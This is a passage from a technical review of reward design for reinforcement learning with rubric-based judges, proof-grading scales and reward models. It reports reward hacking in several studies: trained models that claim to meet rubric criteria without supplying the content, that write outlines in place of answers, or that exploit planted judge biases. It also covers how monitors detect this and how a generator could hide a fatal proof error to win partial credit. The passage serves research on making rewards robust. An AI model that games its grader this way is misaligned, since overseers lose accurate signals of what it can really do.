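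One false award can change what GRPO teaches. Suppose that four responses earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and that 0.2 of the first response's reward is for content it does not contain. Its advantage is +1.15, so training encourages it. Without the false award, its advantage would be −0.30 and training would discourage it. In general, removing an award of size *d* from one response in a group of *G* reduces its lead over the group's average by

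$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right).$$

The advantage changes sign if the original lead was smaller than this, so a small error is enough to reverse it when the responses in a group have similar scores. Fan and Yoon recalculated the advantages in groups recorded during training and confirmed that such reversals can occur.

### Taking the lowest of three scores

Their remedy brings back graded scores as a safeguard. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: satisfaction, for whether the response fulfils the requirement; coverage, for whether it contains the required information or action; and support, for whether the response and the permitted evidence back this up. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

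$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{sat}},\, u_{\text{cov}},\, u_{\text{sup}}).$$

In the stent example, a coverage score of 0 cancels the credit even if the judge gives full marks for satisfaction. A response that states the wrong sample size for a study has the opposite problem, because it covers the point without satisfying it. A similar score for the whole response caps the total, so unsupported claims elsewhere also reduce credit. If a response contains one of two required parts, the judge can give it a coverage score of 0.5, whereas a judge limited to yes or no has to round up or down.

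With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. The method also rewrites unclear criteria, adjusts their weights and rewards responses that let a small model answer factual questions. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and the score on questions about dental X-rays by 2.6 points.

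This modestly supports the remedy. Dr. GRPO, which leaves the judge unchanged and drops the division by the standard deviation, scored 13.3 on the same health conversations. Each result comes from a single training run. The version without evidence checks still used a graded satisfaction score, so the comparison tests the additional checks, not graded scoring itself. The same judge also assigns all three scores in one reading, so misreading a response can inflate all of them.

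### Splitting compound criteria

A simpler remedy is to avoid compound criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends that each criterion test one thing. In its example, a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first U.S. president and to mention his two terms should be split into two.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how splitting compound criteria changes benchmark scores. They took compound criteria from the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench Professional, divided each one's points equally among its parts, and had the same judge regrade the same responses. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores in the affected conversations by 18.9 points, because responses that met only some of the requirements now earned partial credit. Splitting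 criteria that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, because meeting one option no longer earned full credit. The ranking of six models stayed the same.

The 18.9-point rise suggests that this judge usually enforced every part. Once a two-part criterion is split, a response that meets one part earns half the points. If the judge had been giving such responses full credit more than half the time, splitting would have lowered their scores. The contrast with Mahmoud and colleagues' results may come from the wording, since "all of the following" is harder to overlook than an "and" in the middle of a sentence. Training may matter too, because none of these responses came from a model that had learned to exploit this judge.

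Splitting a requirement into parts makes the hidden partial credit explicit, and under a weighted sum, points for the easy part can then make up for missing the essential one. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a physician may have wanted the parts to count only together. In that case, the judge could assess each part separately, and the response would earn credit only if it met all of them. This would give the judge simpler questions without rewarding half an answer, although neither their experiment nor Mahmoud and colleagues' tested it in training.

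It is also hard to say how many criteria need splitting. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6 percent of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as compound, but a majority of five judges agreed on only 11.3 percent.

### Making the judge quote its evidence

Stricter instructions can also improve a judge. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger model's answers and then continued with reinforcement learning. The larger model had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize its score. On science questions, the trained model increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without supplying the content. After 600 updates, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of its responses for such claims.

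The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave these responses an average score of 0.830. In 41.2 percent of groups, all eight responses received full credit, so the hidden tier had brought back the ties that partial credit is supposed to break, now at the top of the scale.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average for all responses fell to 0.422. Software then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one, which lowered the average to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the regrading rather than the software check. The judge could recognize missing content once its instructions described the problem. The experiment does not show whether the warning about claims or the demand for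 quotations helped more, because both were added at once.

Such instructions work best against exploits that someone has already noticed. In another run, the larger model had no instruction to maximize its score, and the trained model learned a different shortcut, writing outlines instead of answers. Regrading lowered the trained model's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also tried preparing the small model with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which it writes its own text and learns from the probabilities the larger model gives each next word. After reinforcement learning, regrading lowered this model's score only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the researchers regraded only flagged responses, and the search had flagged just 1.7 percent of this model's, so the score could not fall much. When GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every response in a held-out science test, OPD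 had a smaller advantage over imitation, scoring 0.735 against 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

All of this regrading took place after training, so it shows how much false credit the original judge gave, but not what a model would learn if the stricter judge supplied the reward.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge unchanged but makes its errors harder to exploit reliably. At each training step, the method ignores a random subset of each rubric's criteria. It ignores the same criteria for every response to a prompt, so the scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is counted.

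If the method drops each criterion with probability *f*, a response's lead over its group shrinks on average by the same factor for every response, which GRPO's division removes. What changes is how much the lead varies from step to step. Its variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where *δ* is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion *k* and the group's average verdict. A lead of four points that comes from one criterion has four times the variance of the same lead spread evenly over four criteria. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

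They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reference scores on other benchmarks. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's peak reference scores and their averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late average | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
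| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With half of the criteria left out, the share of criteria that the training judge passed but the stronger judge rejected fell from 40.4 to 37.2 percent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent in science. Leaving out similar criteria together helped further, because a near-duplicate could no longer reward the same shortcut. Leaving out 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group, also did worse than ordinary training on HealthBench-Hard, averaging 27.0 late in training.

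Random omission mostly slows the decline, since the peak scores differ little. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have scored 67.5, about ten points above the best late average. But stopping there requires knowing when the peak has passed, which can't be determined from the training reward.

### Noticing when exploitation begins

Methods for detecting exploitation are hard to test because nobody knows exactly when it starts in a normal training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with CHERRL, a training environment in which the judge has a known bias. A response earns an ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it has an irrelevant feature, such as a certain format or self-praise. Comparing the reward with and without the bonus shows when the model begins to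 exploit it.

Qwen3-4B, trained with each of four biases on each of two datasets, exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. Exploitation began between updates 68 and 478. On each dataset, it began earlier when the favoured feature was more closely associated with good responses at the start of training. On HealthBench, for example, a favoured tone was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses, and the model began exploiting it at update 68. Self-praise was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, and the model began exploiting it only at update 460.

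If this pattern holds more widely, a model should quickly learn to exploit a judge that accepts half of a compound criterion, because that half is also part of every correct answer. The experiment included no bias of this kind, but early exploitation would fit Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, where 39 percent of new credit was already false at the first measurement.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether software could find the starting points from prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, without being told about the bias. Their detection agent, a language model with tools for comparing early and late responses, had a total error of 120 updates in locating the starting points across the six runs. General coding agents also detected all six cases but located them less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 updates. Two simpler monitors, which examined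 each step in isolation, missed three of the six, and giving one of them the scores did not help. Exploitation appears to be easier to detect by comparing responses over time than by examining any single response. These tests covered one small model with one bias at a time, and the detection agent reports a problem without correcting it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end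 or nearly the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is not

Better judges and earlier stopping cannot add criteria missing from the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), rubrics written by language models may omit an essential criterion or specify it incompletely, so a poor response can earn full reward even if the judge makes no mistakes.

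Mahmoud and colleagues saw signs of this even with the strong judge. They compared the trained medical model with the original on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 for overall quality.

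In the comparison without rubrics, the panel had instructions to favour a short, accurate response over a longer one with several errors, which put the trained model's long answers at some disadvantage. These instructions are a weaker explanation for its lower score for factual correctness. The drop in quality also varied with the questions, and on HealthBench conversations the same training lowered overall quality by only about 0.2 points.

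The researchers suspect that the imbalance in the rubrics is to blame. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Its responses also became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The fact that these changes occurred together does not prove that the imbalance caused them. Training on the same prompts with more weight on the second kind of criteria would test this directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave that to future work.

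## Intermediate grades for mathematical proofs

One wrong step can invalidate every later step that relies on it, so a proof that is 90 percent right may deserve much less than 90 percent of the credit. People who grade proofs handle this differently, with scales that range from two possible scores to eight. The number of possible scores affects how reliably people and models can grade, and what a model learns when the grade is used as its reward.

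### Four grading scales

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) gives two reasons for a scale this fine. First, graders must make some subjective decisions, such as whether a claim needs more justification, and these do less harm when they change a score by one point than when they decide between full marks and zero. Second, a fine scale can credit a solution that proves only some of the necessary steps.

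A marking scheme for each problem lists what earns points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a polynomial problem from the 2025 US olympiad. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further steps. These points are added together, but a solution that stops after the second step can earn at most 3, and one with a flawed proof of the final lemma can earn at most 5.

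Most olympiad solutions score either 0 to 2 or 5 to 7 points out of 7. For IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems for testing models, Luong and colleagues wrote a simpler guideline with only four scores: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect solution with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. They wanted a clear and consistent baseline, but their human experts could still give any score from 0 to 7.

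Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write and check proofs, using three grades meant to mirror how mathematicians assess a proof. A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, a generally correct one with minor errors or missing details earns 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a severe omission earns 0. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used the simplest scale in *The Open Proof Corpus*, for which 13 judges labelled more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect within four weeks. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) write in *RefGrader* that two labels make it practical to grade more proofs but ignore partial credit. They chose four levels for their own data because they expected eight levels to take graders longer and make them less consistent.

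Applying the definitions of each scale to the polynomial problem gives roughly these grades.

| Solution | 0 to 7 | 7, 6, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7 | 1 | correct |
| Complete except for a small gap | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | correct, if the gap is small enough |
| Flawed proof of the final lemma | 5 | 1 | 0 or 0.5 | incorrect |
| Stops after the second step | 3 | 1 | 0 | incorrect |

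### What happens without scores of 2 to 5

Removing the scores from 2 to 5 spares graders the hardest distinctions, such as whether an unfinished argument is worth 3 points or 4. It also limits a model to 1 point unless its proof is nearly complete. Five of the seven points depend on the boundary between 1 and 6, so this scale would be a nearly binary reward, with only a one-point difference between the two lowest scores and between the two highest.

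Leaving out the grades between 1 and 6 hides real differences between solutions. In the table, the solution with a flawed lemma and the one that stops halfway both earn 1, although the first is much closer to a proof. The gap also makes the choice between 1 and 6 matter more. The instructions for IMO-ProofBench's automatic grader rule out 6 points for a solution that lacks the proof of a major component, which suggests a 1 for the flawed lemma. But when Luong and colleagues convert human scores for a related test of graders, they count 4, 5 and 6 as "almost" correct, so a human score of 5 falls on the upper side of the gap.

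On that test, even a perfect grader would be off by an average of 3.9 percent of the scale, because it has to round human scores that fall between the allowed ones. This is small compared with the best tested model's error of 18.4 percent. The rounding matters more for ranking proofs than for passing or failing them. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, uses the same four scores and notes that being unable to give scores from 2 to 5 limits how closely judges' rankings can match human ones.

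Two graders can match exactly more easily when there are fewer possible grades, though their judgments aren't necessarily closer. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges label about a tenth of their proofs, and the labels matched 90.4 percent of the time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The scores were identical for 58 percent of the proofs and within one point for 85 percent.

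However, the average gap between two graders, as a share of full credit, is about the same on both scales. With two labels, 9.6 percent of proofs have a gap of 1, so the average is 0.096. On the 0-to-7 scale, the average gap is 0.62 points, or 0.089 of full credit. The root-mean-square gap, which gives large disagreements more weight, is about 0.31 with two labels and 0.16 on the 0-to-7 scale. The comparison is rough because the proofs differ, but it suggests that human scores from 0 to 7 are not necessarily a noisier reward than human verdicts of correct or incorrect.

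### Why the middle grade is a safe guess

Models have to learn to grade before they can supply a reward, and a middle grade changes what they learn. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, which grades proofs, and a generator, which writes them. Mathematical experts first graded a sample of model-written proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then learned through GRPO to describe the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's grade. If *s* is that grade and *s′* is the prediction, the reward for the prediction is

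$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Suppose the verifier finds a possible fatal error but cannot determine whether it is real. It assigns probability 0.4 to a grade of 0, 0.2 to a grade of 0.5 and 0.4 to a grade of 1. The formula gives its expected reward for each prediction. The other two columns show alternative rewards for comparison.

| Predicted grade | 1 minus the distance | Exact match only | 1 minus the squared distance |
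|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Under the distance reward, the best prediction is 0.5, even though the verifier assigns that grade the lowest probability, because it is never more than 0.5 away from the correct grade. Under an exact-match reward, the best prediction would be 0 or 1.

Under the distance reward, the best prediction is the median of the verifier's beliefs, which is 0.5 whenever neither extreme has a probability above one half. Under exact matching, it is the mode, the most likely grade. Under the squared version, it is the grade nearest the mean, which rewards hedging even more often. If the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the grades 0, 0.5 and 1, the median and the mode are both 0, but the mean is 0.35, so the best prediction under the squared version is 0.5. With a proper scoring rule, the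 verifier would state all three probabilities instead of choosing a single grade.

A grade of 0.5 can mean either that a proof has a minor flaw or that the verifier could not tell whether the proof works. The generator could therefore raise its reward from 0 to 0.5 by making a fatal error harder to find. Exact matching would not remove that incentive. The doubtful proof would get 0 or 1, depending on which grade the verifier thought more likely, so hiding an error could earn the generator full reward but would also risk earning nothing.

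These calculations from the reward formula do not show that the trained verifier hedged. Shao and colleagues also added a check that makes hedging less rewarding. They had noticed that a verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing flaws to justify it. They therefore added a second grader, the meta-verifier, which scores whether the listed flaws exist and justify the grade, and they multiply the verifier's reward by that score.

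Suppose that the meta-verifier gives full marks when the predicted grade is right and an average of *m* when it is off by 0.5. In the example above, predicting 0.5 gives an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.4*m*, and predicting 0 gives 0.4 + 0.1*m*. Hedging with 0.5 therefore gives the higher reward only if *m* is above two-thirds. A verifier that predicts 0.5 for a flawless proof has to invent a flaw, so a good meta-verifier should keep *m* low. In the experiment, adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the grades.

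With only two grades, the distance reward is equivalent to exact matching, so a judge can't gain reward by hedging. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on their correct-or-incorrect labels, also with GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 70.7 to 83.8 percent on 292 proofs of the same kind as the training data, and to 88.1 percent with a majority vote over five readings.

### Rewarding an honest failure

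The generator's reward includes a different kind of partial credit. Models' incorrect proofs rarely include an admission of failure. Dekoninck and colleagues found one in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs they analysed, and o3 generated 109 of those 114. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to rate it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

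They therefore made the generator write a proof followed by an analysis and grade of that proof. If the response follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

Here *s* is the verifier's grade for the proof, *s′* is the generator's grade for its own proof, and *m* is the meta-verification score for the self-analysis. The table gives the reward for each combination of *s* and *s′* when the self-analysis gets full marks (*m* = 1).

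| Generator's own grade | Verifier's grade 0 | Verifier's grade 0.5 | Verifier's grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

An honest failure earns 0.24, an honest half-credit proof 0.62 and an honest success 1. These are again calculations, and they overstate the reward for the dishonest cases, because an analysis that overlooks a known flaw would not get full marks.

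The formula gives credit for admitting failure, which is least likely to encourage giving up when the generator can recognize its own failures. A generator that solves a problem with probability *p* and always grades itself correctly earns 0.24 + 0.76*p* on average, which is never less than the 0.24 it would earn by giving up and admitting it. A generator that always claims success earns only *p* on average, so it would do better to give up and admit it on any problem it solves less than 24 percent of the time.

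GRPO could amplify this credit on problems that are too hard. If all four proofs in a group fail and only one response admits it, GRPO reinforces that admission as strongly as a lone success, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

The generator also has a reason to hedge when it grades itself, since it faces the same distance reward as the verifier. This hedging may be useful on hard problems, where Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proof until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. A model that gives itself 0.5 when in doubt can revise again instead of stopping because it was overconfident and gave itself a 1.

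With extensive search and checking of candidate proofs, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Training with a middle grade can evidently produce a strong prover. Shao and colleagues did not train a version with a binary reward, so it is unknown how much the middle grade contributed.

### Where automatic graders are too generous

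The accuracy of intermediate grades depends on how well the grader can judge unfinished proofs, and several studies have found that graders are weakest at this. Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for errors in olympiad proofs and score them from 0 to 7, without showing it a correct solution. It separated proofs worth 5 points or more from the rest fairly well but gave too much credit to those that humans had scored from 0 to 3. On solutions to the 2025 IMO and US olympiad, its average error was 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 for giving every proof the average human score.

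Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that confirming a complete proof is easier than measuring progress in an incomplete one. A grader may be able to solve the problem but not to finish the approach the proof takes, so it can't judge how much work is left. When they had the grader build a marking scheme from reference solutions, its scores agreed better with human graders' scores.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test with 435 model-written proofs. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It also underscored proofs worth 5 to 7 points, giving them 0.8 points less than it did with the extra material. An unsure grader tends to give scores closer to the middle, as the hedging calculation would predict, but the experiment does not show that a reward for hedging caused this.

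A grader that is too generous by the same amount on every proof would do little harm in GRPO, because adding 1.7 points to every proof in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The grader does still need to rank the proofs correctly. When o3 graded without the reference solution and marking scheme, its rank correlation with experts for proofs of the same problem fell only from 0.50 to 0.44, while its average error grew from 0.96 to 1.68 points. DeepSeek-R1's correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.10, which would leave a training run with almost no useful signal.

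Ospanov and colleagues tested more recent models on proofs with known flaws. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors to match randomly chosen target scores, which produced many proofs in the difficult middle range. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes large gaps more than small ones. The two human experts reached 0.76. When given a reference solution and marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 with standard prompting methods. Without those materials, the best model reached 0.53.

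Not every model was too generous. The table shows how far above or below the human grade four of them graded, on average, when they had the marking scheme.

| Model | One reading | Most common score of 16 | After arguing for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |

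Repeating the grading 16 times barely changed these biases, because a model tended to make the same mistake each time. The last column comes from a method by Ospanov and colleagues. The model first writes the best case it can for each score from 0 to 7, then judges how fair these cases are, returning most often to the scores that look promising. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen. Having to argue for a 2 as well as a 5 may make it harder for the model to award points for a proof that merely looks plausible. However, the method needs a reference solution, and the test covered only 48 proofs.

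### Limiting the judge to pass or fail

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that removing the middle grades would not fix the problem of graders who are bad at partial credit. Human experts graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems on six levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1). Seven language models then graded the same proofs. When the grades are reduced to pass or fail, with 0.9 or more as a pass, the strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent.

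When Gonzalez and colleagues restricted the judges to pass or fail, the same pattern of leniency remained, so the judges' problem is finding errors rather than having too many scores to choose from. At a false pass rate of 38 percent, an incorrect proof earns 0.38 on average, which has the same effect as the unwritten tier in the previous section. A middle grade would at least let an undecided judge give less than full credit.

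Whether a near miss should earn partial credit depends largely on what is wrong with it. Gonzalez and colleagues report that in some subjects, especially analysis, many proofs scored around 0.75, and they warn that a binary reward would discard the signs of partial understanding in them. Their rubric reserves 0.75 for a proof with a small, isolated mistake, but in discussing the results they describe proofs at that level as plausible, with subtle, fatal gaps. Partial credit is reasonable for a small mistake, but training should discourage fatal gaps, and giving such proofs three-quarters of full credit would teach a model to write convincing proofs that do not work.

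A more direct way to reduce false passes is to require several judges to agree. Grayzel had three inexpensive open models grade 1,000 olympiad solutions with access to a reference solution. Human graders agreed with 74 percent of the passes when a majority vote was enough, and with 86 percent when all three models had to pass the proof. Requiring unanimity also reduced the share of good proofs that passed from 91 to 78 percent. DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a stricter version of this rule in its most intensive search, which stops early only if a proof passes all 64 checks.

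### Choosing the best of several proofs

Ma and colleagues compared binary and graded scores by using them to choose among finished proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and human experts scored all of them. The proofs selected by a binary judge, which marks each one correct or incorrect, averaged 2.48 points out of 7. Those selected by ProofGrader, which scores from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that picking the best proof every time would have achieved. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to ties, since a binary judge can't distinguish between adequate and excellent proofs that it has marked correct.

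ProofGrader's success was probably not due to the finer scale alone. It also takes the median score from five readings and has a reference solution and a marking scheme. When o3 scored proofs from 0 to 7 without the solution and scheme, it chose considerably worse ones, so this material accounts for part of ProofGrader's success.

Dekoninck and colleagues found less benefit from a fine scale. They had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and choose one, either by labelling each proof correct or incorrect, or by scoring each from 0 to 7. On the 60 problems for which humans had graded all eight proofs, both methods stopped improving after about five proofs. Comparing proofs in pairs outperformed both by roughly ten percentage points.

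The two experiments also measured success differently. Ma and colleagues counted points, so choosing a proof worth 5 points over one worth 2 improved the result even though neither was complete. Dekoninck and colleagues counted only correct proofs, so the same choice would have gained nothing. Graded scores have an advantage when partial progress is valuable in itself. When only a complete proof will do, they help to the extent that they identify complete proofs.

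Neither experiment used the scores to train the model that wrote the proofs. Such training would exploit the grader's errors far more than choosing among finished proofs does.

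## Continuous and coarse scores from reward models

A reward model usually returns a continuous score instead of one of a few grades, and a judge's probability that a response meets a criterion is also continuous. Continuous scores have no grade cutoffs for optimized responses to cluster around. They also let optimization exploit small grading errors, because even a slight increase in the score raises the reward.

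### Equally good responses with different scores

Suppose two responses to a prompt are equally good, but a reward model scores them 0.71 and 0.74. In a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 would make both scores 0.7, and the model being trained would learn nothing from the pair. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 would make them 0.70 and 0.75, because the boundary at 0.725 falls between the original scores, and the advantages would again be −1 and +1.

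The error matters less when the group also contains real differences in quality. Adding two bad responses scored at 0.30 gives the good ones +0.93 and +1.07 and the bad ones −1.00 each. Grading errors therefore dominate mainly when all the responses are about equally good, which should happen more often as a model improves.

These errors can be large. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, an incorrect answer.

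They propose two measures of a reward model. Discriminative ability is how often a better response outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance *ε*. Specificity is how often two equally good responses score within *ε* of each other. Suppose that classes of quality lie one unit apart and that errors spread evenly over half a unit in each direction, so a better response never scores below a worse one. For neighbouring classes, the two measures are

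$$D = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon).$$

At a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5 percent but specificity is 19 percent. No tolerance raises the average of the two above 5/6, whereas the midway threshold described earlier brings both to 100 percent. A continuous score can therefore rank quality perfectly and still reward differences that don't matter.

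### Why true quality rises and then falls

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which true quality falls as the training reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without the expense of human ratings by using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one for reference scores.

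They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by sampling *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-*n*). Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The reference scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

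with different values of *α* and *β* for each method. The best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more preference data generally gave better reference scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a reward model almost nothing. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early.

Simple random error cannot explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality *X* and an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed, the expected share of a gain in score that reflects real quality is

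$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.10 for quality and 0.02 for error, 96 percent of the gain is real. If the responses become more alike and the standard deviation of quality drops to 0.01, only 20 percent is real. But the share never becomes negative, so further optimization should still help a little. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must break these assumptions or that another mechanism is involved. Errors that a model can learn to produce are one possible explanation.

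According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the earlier work did not identify an explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which grading errors do the most damage. Their theorem starts with a function *f* that turns a response's true reward into its training reward. It assumes that the true rewards of the starting model's responses spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the training rewards do too. The grader can therefore attach scores to the wrong responses, but the overall distribution of scores stays the same. If *τ* is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible training against these scores yields an average true reward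 of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\tau}\, du}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)}.$$

Here *f*⁻¹(*u*) is the true reward of a response that scores *u*, and the exponential is that response's weight. At *τ* = 0.2, the top tenth of scores gets about 40 percent of the total weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.4 percent. Misranking bad responses does little harm because the trained model rarely writes them.

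In one set of calculations, a grader that ranks the best responses in reverse order looks acceptable at first, but response quality collapses as optimization continues. A grader that correctly ranks only the best 10 percent of responses leads to nearly optimal quality after moderate optimization.

A coarse scale introduces a different error by giving the best responses the same score. The theorem doesn't cover ties, because they change the distribution of scores, but the general solution behind the theorem still applies. That solution multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its score. The table applies it to a grader that scores the bottom 80 percent of responses correctly and treats the top 20 percent in one of three ways. The tied responses all score 0.9.

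| Scores for the top fifth | Average true reward, *τ* = 0.2 | *τ* = 0.05 | *τ* close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| All tied | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reversed | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

As *τ* gets smaller, allowing more optimization, quality rises and then levels off if the top responses are tied. If their scores are reversed, quality rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In this simple model, a scale too coarse at the top limits progress, while a fine scale with the wrong order can undo it. The choice of scale depends on whether the grader can tell the best responses apart.

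Zhang and colleagues tried to give rubrics that ability. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, compared two strong responses, and added or refined criteria to separate them. In one medical example, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and additive scoring. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of the stronger Qwen3-8B.

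| Responses used to refine the rubric | General prompts (%) | Health (%) | Finance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

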